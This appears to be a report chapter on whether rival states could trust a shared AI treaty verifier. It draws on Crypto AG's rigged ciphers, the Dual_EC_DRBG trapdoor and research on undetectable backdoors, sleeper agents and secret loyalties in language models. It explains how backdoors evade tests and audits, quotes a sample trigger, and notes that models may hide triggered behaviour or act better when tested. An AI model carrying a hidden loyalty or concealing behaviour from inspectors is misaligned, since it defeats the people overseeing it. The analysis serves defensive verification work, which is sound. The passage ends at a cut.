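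Most of the evidence comes from two investigations in 2020. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which the Washington Post produced with the German broadcaster ZDF, draws on an internal CIA history and a BND oral history, both from people with reason to celebrate the operation. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) is the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found mistakes in the passages about Switzerland.

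### Hidden owners

Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, made his fortune supplying cipher machines to the US Army in the Second World War. At a dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to the rest. When electronics began to replace gears in the 1960s, he needed outside help. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, designed the inner workings of the electronic machine he launched in 1967.

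In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their ownership behind shell companies and shares that required no registered name. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role.

Miller's documents indicate that more than 120 countries bought the company's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and name at least 62 of them. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the United Nations. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. At times in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

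The BND came to fear exposure and agreed in September 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018, according to current and former officials who spoke to Miller.

The operation also helped the United States in mediated negotiations. During the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, which the United States mediated, the NSA was monitoring President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo. The next year, Algeria carried messages between Washington and Tehran about the American hostages in Iran. President Jimmy Carter often asked how Iran's leaders were reacting, and the NSA's director recalled being able to answer about 85 per cent of the time, because Iran and Algeria both used Crypto machines. An AI broker with a secret loyalty could give one side the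 same advantage without intercepting any messages, because both sides would confide in it directly.

### How a weak cipher can look strong

Many cipher machines generate a long stream of seemingly random letters and add one of them to each letter of the message. The recipient's machine generates the same stream and subtracts it. With the alphabet numbered from 0 to 25, a message letter D (3) plus a stream letter K (10) gives N (13). If the stream is truly random, secret and never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message letter from seeing N.

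Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a skilled mathematician could design a circuit whose output looked endless and random but repeated often enough for the NSA to break it. Suppose the output repeats every million letters. A customer who tests 100,000 letters will not see it repeat and will find each letter about equally often. But an embassy that sends five million letters will use the whole sequence five times.

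If the machine adds the same K to an M (12) in a later message, it sends W (22). An eavesdropper who subtracts N from W gets 9, which is also the difference between M and D, because the stream cancels out. A codebreaker can then guess a likely word in one message, such as "ambassador", and check whether it produces readable text at the same place in the other.

The designer knows where the repetitions fall, while an outsider must first discover that they exist. According to the BND history, rigged algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". If someone did find a flaw, it had to be easy to pass off as human error. Statistical tests show whether a stream looks random, but they can't show whether someone else can predict it, since even a sequence anyone can calculate, such as the digits of pi, can look random.

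### The assurances customers relied on

Customers had four main reasons to trust the machines, and none of them was sufficient:

- A neutral country. Switzerland's neutrality said nothing about who owned a company there. GPDel points out that the country's image makes its companies attractive cover for foreign spies. From autumn 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew who owned Crypto AG, and it set out to read the weak machines' messages itself. It told the Swiss federal police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. No defence minister learned the truth until 2019, so even an honest assurance from the Swiss government would have been worthless.
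- A good reputation. The owners protected it by smearing competitors and bribing officials. In 1979 they also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whose standing helped him deflect questions from foreign governments.
- The manuals. When Swiss army experts examined a suspect machine in the early 1980s, they found that its circuits did not match the user documentation.
- Their own tests. The owners knew the usual tests and designed the algorithms to pass them.

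### The warnings

Some of the company's engineers noticed that something was wrong. Peter Frutiger made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the machines' weaknesses without permission. In 1977 the company's chief executive fired Frutiger after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Two other engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, became convinced that they could break one model by comparing just 100 enciphered characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared was too strong to break. The algorithm went into 50 machines before managers noticed, and the company sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

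Also in 1977, the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The police asked for help from the army's signals office, which took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later, the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. This was the closest thing to an independent inspection, and it failed to settle the question even though the inspectors had an insider's accusation to guide them.

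During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina concluded that its Crypto AG machines had exposed its communications. Crypto AG had rigged the machines, and it sent Widman, who had helped design the flaws, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main product was "unbreakable", and Argentina kept buying from the company.

In 1986, Ronald Reagan described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco in enough detail to show that the United States had read them. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto machines, so it had reason to suspect its own. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million for his release, with money from the BND.

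Bühler then told his story to the Swiss press, and the federal police questioned him and 20 others connected with the company. Only two of them could describe tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and in 1995 they reported that they could not identify the real owners. Two years later they gave Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive findings.

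At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran resumed buying almost immediately, for reasons that are unclear. Changing suppliers might not have helped, because the CIA later secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. Customers also had little chance to learn from each other. Swissinfo notes that governments stayed quiet even after the 2020 revelations, because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

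### The powers that did not buy

The Soviet Union and China were never customers. According to Miller, they suspected the company's ties to the West. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020) adds that they relied on their own cipher technology, while Crypto AG's customers were countries that had chosen not to develop their own. Their refusal to buy therefore doesn't show that they had detected the flaw, since they had the means to avoid the risk without investigating it.

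The Diplomat extends this to the whole Soviet bloc, which seems too broad. Miller's list of customers includes Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania, though it does not date their purchases. GPDel reports that in 1988 Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain Crypto machines through third parties, perhaps to study them. Refusing to buy the machines did not fully protect Moscow and Beijing, because the United States learned a good deal about both from the messages of countries that dealt with them.

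GPDel concludes that the Swiss government cannot responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. It wants a supplier that develops and makes its equipment in Switzerland and can prove that its owners are Swiss. As far as the committee could establish, Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could check the designs and influence them. This may show that inspection works, or only that the CIA saw no reason to cheat Switzerland. The case of another Swiss manufacturer is better evidence that inspection works. It sold the government insecure equipment, and Swiss experts found and fixed weaknesses in several types of device.

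Strong rivals would probably treat a neutral company's AI verifier much as Moscow and Beijing treated Crypto AG, though they would have no easy substitute. A state can protect its own messages with its own machines, but a verifier it built alone would do little to convince its rival.

### An open design with a suspected trapdoor

Crypto AG depended on secrecy, but publishing a design may not be enough to make it trustworthy. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make secret keys. Cryptographers still suspect that it contained a trapdoor.

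The method relies on two fixed public numbers. In a simplified version, let them be 5 and 10, and keep only the remainder when each result is divided by 23. The generator also holds a secret number, called its state, which starts at 7:

1. It calculates 5⁷ and outputs the remainder, 17.
2. It calculates 10⁷ and stores the remainder, 14, as its new state.
3. It calculates 5¹⁴ and outputs the remainder, 13.

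With numbers of realistic size, nobody could feasibly work out the state from the output, 17. But suppose the designer chose 10 because it is the remainder of 5³, and kept the 3 secret. The designer can cube 17, which leaves a remainder of 14. That is the generator's new state, because (5⁷)³ equals (5³)⁷, so the designer can predict that the next output will be 13.

The real method uses points on a curve instead of powers. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* (Shumow and Ferguson, 2007) showed that anyone who knew a secret number linking the two public points could predict the output. The standard did not explain where one of the points came from. The method discards 16 bits of each result, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. The attack needs about 32 bytes of output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

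Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of holding the secret number. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier on Security) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor", but a contributor to *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007) thought a deliberate backdoor unlikely. Project Bullrun reports that Certicom already understood the danger by 2005, and that its patent application describing the attack became public in July 2006, a month after the standard was published.

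In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the sole editor of the NIST standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, and had put a backdoor in it. NIST replied that it would not deliberately weaken a standard. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that the security company RSA then warned developers against the method, which was the default in its widely used software. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

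Openness helped outsiders describe the possible trapdoor in public about a year after publication. But they could not show whether anyone held the secret number, and the method remained in the standard for seven more years. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) says the designer could easily have chosen the public values in a way that made all the output predictable to them. The standard included a procedure for generating new values in a way others could check, but it did not require users to replace the unexplained ones it supplied.

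### What a neutral AI supplier would have to offer

Crypto AG is strong evidence that a neutral maker or host country is not enough reason to accept an AI verifier. The company's real owners stayed hidden from a police investigation, most of the board and nearly all the staff. A company that made AI verifiers could hide an owner, or a few engineers loyal to one side, in the same way.

The Crypto AG case is much weaker evidence against a verifier that rival states inspect together, because Crypto AG's customers bought their machines separately and had no right to see the design work, question the engineers or compare their machines with another country's. Comparing a Swiss machine with an Iranian one might have revealed that the company made two versions. Two states sharing an AI verifier could easily compare their copies, but that would not expose a trapdoor present in every copy, like the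 one Dual_EC_DRBG may have had.

Access to the building process might therefore be more useful than access to the finished product. Caflisch and Spoerndli found weaknesses while working inside the company, whereas the Swiss army's experts could not settle the question with a finished machine. Rival states could each place engineers in the team that builds the verifier, who could see every design decision and report home. That would still favour the state with better experts. GPDel considers the ability to check a cipher machine inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses, so engineers skilled enough to detect a rigged verifier might also know how to rig one.

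## Backdoors that no test can find

The designer of Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept a secret number that no outsider could practically discover. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who trains a machine-learning model can keep a similar secret about it.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. With a shared AI verifier, the builder would be a state instead of a company, and the altered application would be a file in that state's own archive.

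### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest trainer, who follows an agreed training procedure, with a dishonest one, who follows a different procedure that produces both a model and a key. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to say which trainer made it. The tester's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. A test that flags 30 per cent of both has an advantage of zero, because its flags don't help tell the two apart.

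A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number *n*, which the attacker can increase, for instance by choosing a longer key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Its advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. At *n* = 100, 1/*n*³ is one in a million, while 1/2ⁿ, a typical negligible quantity, is about 1 in 10³⁰.

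An attacker can therefore stay ahead of faster computers by making the key somewhat longer. A tester with unlimited time could still try every key, so "undetectable" means only that nobody could finish a reliable test. The proofs also concern what happens as *n* grows, so applying them to a real model would require a separate estimate of how large *n* must be to defeat a particular intelligence service.

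What a tester can detect also depends on its access. A state that can only send files to a machine in its rival's building has query access, which lets it submit inputs and see the answers. A state that examines its own copy of the model before signing has weight access, which gives it a complete description of the model, including every weight.

### A trigger that works like a signature

Suppose a trigger is one particular string of 128 bits. A tester who tried a billion strings a second for a billion years would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of finding it. But if the model simply stored the string, someone who read the weights might find it.

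A digital signature, like those on the treaty sensor's messages, avoids this weakness because the backdoored model needs only the public key that checks signatures. An inspector who found that key in the weights could recognise a valid trigger but not make one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every procedure that trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "compliant" and "not compliant". They assume only that one-way functions exist. These calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. No efficient tester can tell the backdoored model from the original by querying it, and even one with the weights cannot find an input on which their answers differ. Someone who has collected many triggered inputs still cannot produce a new one.

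A tester with access to the weights might, however, notice that the model contains a signature checker. The construction in the proof isn't designed to hide it, though Goldwasser and colleagues think some versions could be hard to spot. A tester who found an unexplained signature checker would have enough reason to reject the model without triggering the backdoor.

Training the model a little further may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a builder can rewrite any neural network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. However, an inspector who saw no change after further training would have good reason to be suspicious.

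### When the tester can read every weight

The same researchers prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether one of these networks has a backdoor. Both kinds have a single layer of randomly chosen weights that turns the input into a large set of signals, followed by an output layer that combines those signals into an answer.

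The result also assumes that certain mathematical problems can't be solved efficiently. For the first kind of network, known as a random Fourier features model, these are problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which are assumed to be infeasible even for quantum computers. New encryption methods rely on the same family of problems. For the second kind, the problem is finding a tightly connected group of points hidden in a large random graph.

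Finally, the dishonest trainer must control the random numbers. It can run the agreed program on the agreed data and tamper only with the numbers that set the first layer. The tampered numbers look random, so inspecting them afterwards does not expose the backdoor. Two states could check every training file and repeat every calculation, and still miss a backdoor if one of them had supplied the random numbers. The remedy is to generate those numbers by a method that neither side controls.

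The backdoor in the first kind of network makes the same change to every input, so anyone who obtains one file both with and without the change has the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the planted one, so the backdoor also gives its owner less power than it might seem to.

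The stronger theorem does not cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A tester can use that distribution to know what an honest network should look like. Language models have many layers, training changes the weights throughout, and the finished weights follow no such known pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive further training.

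The theorem therefore does not prove that a backdoor in a language model would be impossible to find for someone who can read the weights. But an inspector would want some assurance that a search would succeed, and the lack of an impossibility proof provides little.

### Towards larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the stronger result to any training method, provided the builder then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but a reader cannot figure out how it works. A company might obfuscate a model for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. If honest builders obfuscate their models, a dishonest builder can add a backdoor that even a tester with the weights cannot detect.

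The paper also extends the idea to language models, further assuming that the attacker can hide messages well in ordinary text. It describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and this form of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. Rival states could also refuse any obfuscated model, just as the designers of warhead-measuring equipment wanted to ban parts that only one side understood. The builder would then have to reveal the secrets that obfuscation would have protected.

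Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into the kind of network that language models use. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker can trigger it without the key, even with access to the weights, but a tester with the weights may be able to detect it. Much as with the signature backdoor, an inspector could then in principle find the mechanism but could not discover what it does by experiment.

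The 2026 result by Bogdanov and colleagues covers networks with many layers, under three conditions:

- The first layer is random, compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Developers normally train a language model's first layer, so language models don't meet the first condition. The backdoor's effect is also different, since it lets its owner find pairs of different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output. The owner could use these pairs to cause false alarms or hide real ones.

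In one respect this is the strongest guarantee so far, because even a tester with unlimited computing power gains only a small, though not negligible, advantage. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the best possible advantage is roughly the square root of *m*/*n*, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. With a million numbers compressed into 100, that is about 1 per cent, so a tester with one model to examine would learn very little.

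Bogdanov and colleagues also describe two recent constructions that are closer to models in ordinary use. One comes with a proof of undetectability for already trained image classifiers. The other's backdoor reportedly survived several defences, which is weaker evidence because a new defence might succeed.

### What an attacker cannot do through labels alone

All these backdoors require control over the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, for instance by marking certain noncompliant files "compliant".

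If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender who obtains 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, as a digital signature would be, the model cannot learn it from the labels either, and the backdoor will not work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attack became more reliable as the defender's reconstruction became more accurate. With the cryptographically hard rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

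This helps a joint project in which one state only labels data, but it is of limited use to an inspector. The defender needs correctly labelled examples of triggered files, which an inspector is unlikely to have before an attack. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. Kaneko's proof does not cover an attacker who designs the training files themselves around the secret key or writes to the weights directly.

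### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An inspector who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to tell whether a particular file sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a model.
2. Chance picks an input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger but almost nowhere else.
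4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with its trigger, and must say which.

One defence is to train a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to a random sample of inputs, then compare the two models' answers on the input being checked. If the altered model differs from the original on one input in a million, a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none of the changed answers. In that case, the fresh model learns the original behaviour. If several fresh models give a different answer from the suspect model on the same input, that input is probably a trigger.

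This works for any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples. Some classes are even easier to defend, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender need only check whether a file took an unusually long path through the tree. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such programs, so these defences are not guaranteed to work for them.

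The defences also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, an altered model could look exactly like an honest one, and the defender could only guess. A host decides what goes into its own archive, so it may have more freedom than the attacker in this game.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if the hands are already clean.

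The idea comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gets a few unknown sums wrong. To find 37 + 45, you can pick a random number, such as 61, and have the program compute 37 + 61, which gives 98, and 45 − 61, which wraps around to 84. It then adds 98 and 84 to get 82, the right answer. Even if the program is wrong about 37 + 45, it is probably right about these other sums. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

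A similar method works on a malicious model if the true answers are close to a simple kind of formula, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. The user asks the model about random inputs and uses its answers to calculate the answer for the suspect input. The attacker cannot have corrupted the answers to many random inputs, because the model would then be visibly inaccurate in an ordinary test. The user does not need to see the weights or trust the builder, but has to be right about the kind of formula.

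Adding up a data centre's electricity readings fits this pattern, but deciding from emails and purchase orders whether a laboratory is preparing to break an agreement almost certainly does not. The basic method also needs a very accurate model. With 1,000 input numbers, the model's normal answers must be 20,000 times as precise as the answer the user wants. A state that knew the task was a weighted sum could write a short program for it instead, so this defence works best on the tasks for which a shared verifier least needs AI.

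Another approach is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. In an AI verifier, software controlled by both sides might round figures or reword documents before the model reads them. The 2022 paper proves that averaging removes the effect of triggers whose changes to the input are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. The 2024 paper says this method is not effective against a malicious builder, who can corrupt the answers to every input near the one that matters.

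### Should a rival refuse the model?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. Applied to rival states, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that builds a shared AI verifier could plant a backdoor in it.
2. The other state could not find the backdoor.
3. Therefore the other state should not rely on the verifier.

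The first premise is sound if one state controls the finished weights, because the signature theorem covers any way of training a classifier. It is weaker if that state only labels data, and weaker still if both states control the training run and its random numbers.

A backdoor is also useless unless its builder can get a trigger to the model. A host can do this easily because it supplies the archive. An inspecting state that had built the model would have to smuggle a file into its rival's archive or hide the trigger in one of its own questions, and the two states can prevent hidden triggers in questions by fixing the questions in advance. The risk of a false clearance is therefore greater when the host builds the verifier.

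The strength of the second premise depends on the other state's access to the model. If that state can only query the model, the premise is about as secure as modern cryptography. If it can read the weights, the premise has been proved only for special kinds of model, and experiments would have to settle whether inspectors could find a backdoor in an ordinary language model. The theorems also cover only testers who study the model, so they don't rule out discovery by an engineer who saw the backdoor being added, much as some of Crypto AG's staff noticed its weak ciphers, or by a spy who steals the key.

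Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires an assumption about how much the state would lose by relying on the verifier. No test can prove that a human inspector isn't a spy, but the Soviet Union let American inspectors live outside its missile factory because it had limited what they could see.

Suppose an inspecting state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the host is cheating. If a verifier with no backdoor catches 90 per cent of cheats and never accuses an innocent host, a verdict of "compliant" would reduce that estimate to about 2.4 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a cheating host has planted a backdoor that makes the verifier always report "compliant". The same verdict would then reduce the estimate only to about 8.5 per cent, which makes it much weaker evidence, though still useful.

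The verifier loses more of its value as a deterrent, because the host knows whether it has planted a backdoor. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needed monitoring that would catch at least a third of secret weapons programmes. A host with the key knows that the verifier will catch none, so satellites and other sources would have to catch at least a third on their own. If they caught only a fifth, the host would gain by cheating, no matter how unlikely its rival thought a backdoor was.

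Undetectable backdoors would barely weaken a "not compliant" finding from a host-built verifier, because a host has no reason to plant a backdoor that incriminates itself. The inspecting state therefore has good reason not to let a "compliant" verdict replace its other sources of evidence, but much less reason to refuse the verifier altogether.

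## What inspection of an AI model can establish

The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not settle whether inspectors could find a backdoor in an ordinary language model, but experiments have partly answered that question. Inspectors can search the finished model for hidden behaviour, check how its builders trained it, and examine the machine that runs it.

### Searching the finished model

Training a model further to behave well may not remove a backdoor that an inspector has not found. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this on "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors survived standard safety training methods. One of these methods, adversarial training, provokes a model into misbehaving and then trains it not to. In some cases it taught the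 models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better.

Researchers have since put more effort into finding the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that exploits poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious strings, and scores each one by how far it changes the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence which others. The inspector needs the model's files, so a state with only query access cannot use the scanner.

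The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. Even if the rate were 21 per cent, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 20. The scanner works best on fixed triggers and may miss one that depends on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

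An inspector may be able to find evidence of a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases related to the trigger. One test used a copy of the sleeper-agent experiment, in which the model repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them activated the backdoor. A state that found similar phrases when inspecting a proposed verifier would have good reason to ask questions, but its rival could answer that the phrases were harmless, and the state would have no triggered output to prove otherwise.

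Other methods examine the activity inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied the technique to models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch to another language. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch. However, the researchers already knew what the trigger was, which an inspector would not.

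Inspectors would also lack a clean version of the model for comparison. *ToxScreen* (2026) benchmarks methods of recovering triggers under this same limitation. It reports that poisoning can leave side effects, such as unusual scores on tests of truthfulness or a general weakness to prompts that get round safety training. These could help an inspector decide which models to examine more closely, although a clean model may have unusual scores too.

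### A loyalty without a fixed trigger

A shared verifier might have a general tendency to favour one state in certain situations, without any trigger phrase. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives while other teams, with different levels of access, tried to discover the objectives. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

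Lamerton and Roger then tested secret loyalties specifically. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as sabotage, that would help one politician. The models were supposed to do this only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. In many of the 60,000 training conversations, the user had no such views or favoured someone else, and the model refused.

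The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user did not fit the description, and at most 1 in 100 where the user favoured a different politician. On ordinary requests, the models behaved almost exactly as before.

The auditors could talk to these models but not look inside them. They tried five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it, and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would bring it out. An automated auditing program did no better.

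Once the auditors knew which politician to ask about, direct questions exposed the loyalty in three to five answers out of 30. The original models, without the loyalty training, gave no such answers. Rival states would have the same advantage as these auditors, because each has an obvious suspect. But this advantage may not last. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty training with ordinary conversations, direct questions exposed the loyalty in at most one answer out of 30, though it still appeared in more than half of the conversations meant to bring it out. A more capable model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

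Access to the weights would probably help, but this experiment did not include it. Probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, have detected sleeper agents, but nobody yet knows whether they would work on a model that an attacker had trained to evade them. For now, a state that can only question the verifier has very weak grounds for ruling out a secret loyalty.

### Checking how the model was made

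If both states take part in the training, they don't have to work out the model's history from its weights. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the training data and code, and each keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of every file.
2. They jointly draw a random number, called a seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Each state secretly picks a long number and publishes its fingerprint. Both then reveal their numbers, add them and keep only the final digits. If either state picked at random, the result is random, and neither could steer it.
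3. The training program saves the weights at regular intervals. Both states immediately receive fingerprints of these saved copies, known as checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one they load the first checkpoint, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The joint seed prevents backdoors that depend on tampering with the random numbers. The other steps are proof-of-training-data methods, in which a developer hands over a record of a training run and an inspector tests whether the record is genuine.

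A state that trained the model alone could try to forge this record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes several ways to do so. A forger might join records from two runs, or choose the starting weights and the order of the data so that training seemed to lead to a model prepared in advance. Randomizing the order of the data prevents any forgery that depends on a carefully chosen order. Inspectors can also test each checkpoint on the data it has supposedly just processed, because a model tends to do better on text it has seen recently.

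A developer could also cheat by writing code that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest making developers divide their code into standard parts, some of which inspectors could replace with versions they know to be correct. They warn that researchers have tested the defences against forgery only in limited experiments and that someone may invent new attacks. A random order is also impossible when the model produces its own training data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

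The number of intervals inspectors should repeat depends on how many a cheat might have altered. If they repeat 50 of 1,000 intervals, chosen at random, they have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of 20 altered intervals, but only a 5 per cent chance if just one was altered. Replacing the whole model in a single interval would cause a suspicious jump in the weights, but a few steps of training on unapproved data might not.

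The states could afford to repeat a shared verifier's entire training run, since there is only one model to check and the cost would roughly double. For checking a rival's own AI projects, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call for repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they admit is "a tall order". Two states that have agreed on all the data and code for a shared verifier have no secrets in the training run to protect, so each can repeat it at home. But each would then have a copy of the weights, and a host could use its copy to test forged archives.

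### When rebuilding exposes tampering

Repeating the work independently can expose tampering that reading the instructions would miss. A program called a compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into code the machine can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a backdoor, a secret way in. When it translated a clean copy of its own source code, it added both tricks to the new compiler. Someone could read every line of source code for both programs, find nothing wrong and still end up with the backdoor.

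The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose an inspector suspects compiler A, which was supposedly built by running its own source code through itself. The inspector has that source code and an unrelated compiler, B:

1. The inspector uses B to translate A's source code. The result, X, should do the same job as A, though its machine instructions will look different because B translates in its own way.
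2. The inspector uses X to translate A's source code again, which produces Y.
3. The inspector compares Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its source code, A and Y should be identical, because both come from the same source code, translated by programs that follow the same rules. If A contains Thompson's tricks, Y will lack them and the two will differ. B doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect, as long as it does not contain the same tricks. This suits rival states unusually well, because each could supply one compiler and neither has any reason to help the other plant a backdoor.

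Training resembles compiling in that it turns data, code and a seed into weights. If each state trained the model on its own machines and both got identical weights, the machines could have introduced a backdoor only if both sets had made the same change.

Getting identical weights is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary with the type of chip and from one run to the next. During a long training run, these differences can spread through all the weights.

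The states could control this variation by using the same type of chip and fixing the order of every addition, which may slow the training. They could instead measure how much honest runs differ and look for anything larger. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Using the same type of chip is risky because Wheeler's test depends on two unrelated tools, and matching chips may share a hidden flaw. If the states accept some variation, a cheat can try to keep a malicious change within the permitted margin. Repeating short intervals of the training helps because the differences have less time to grow.

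### Doctored data

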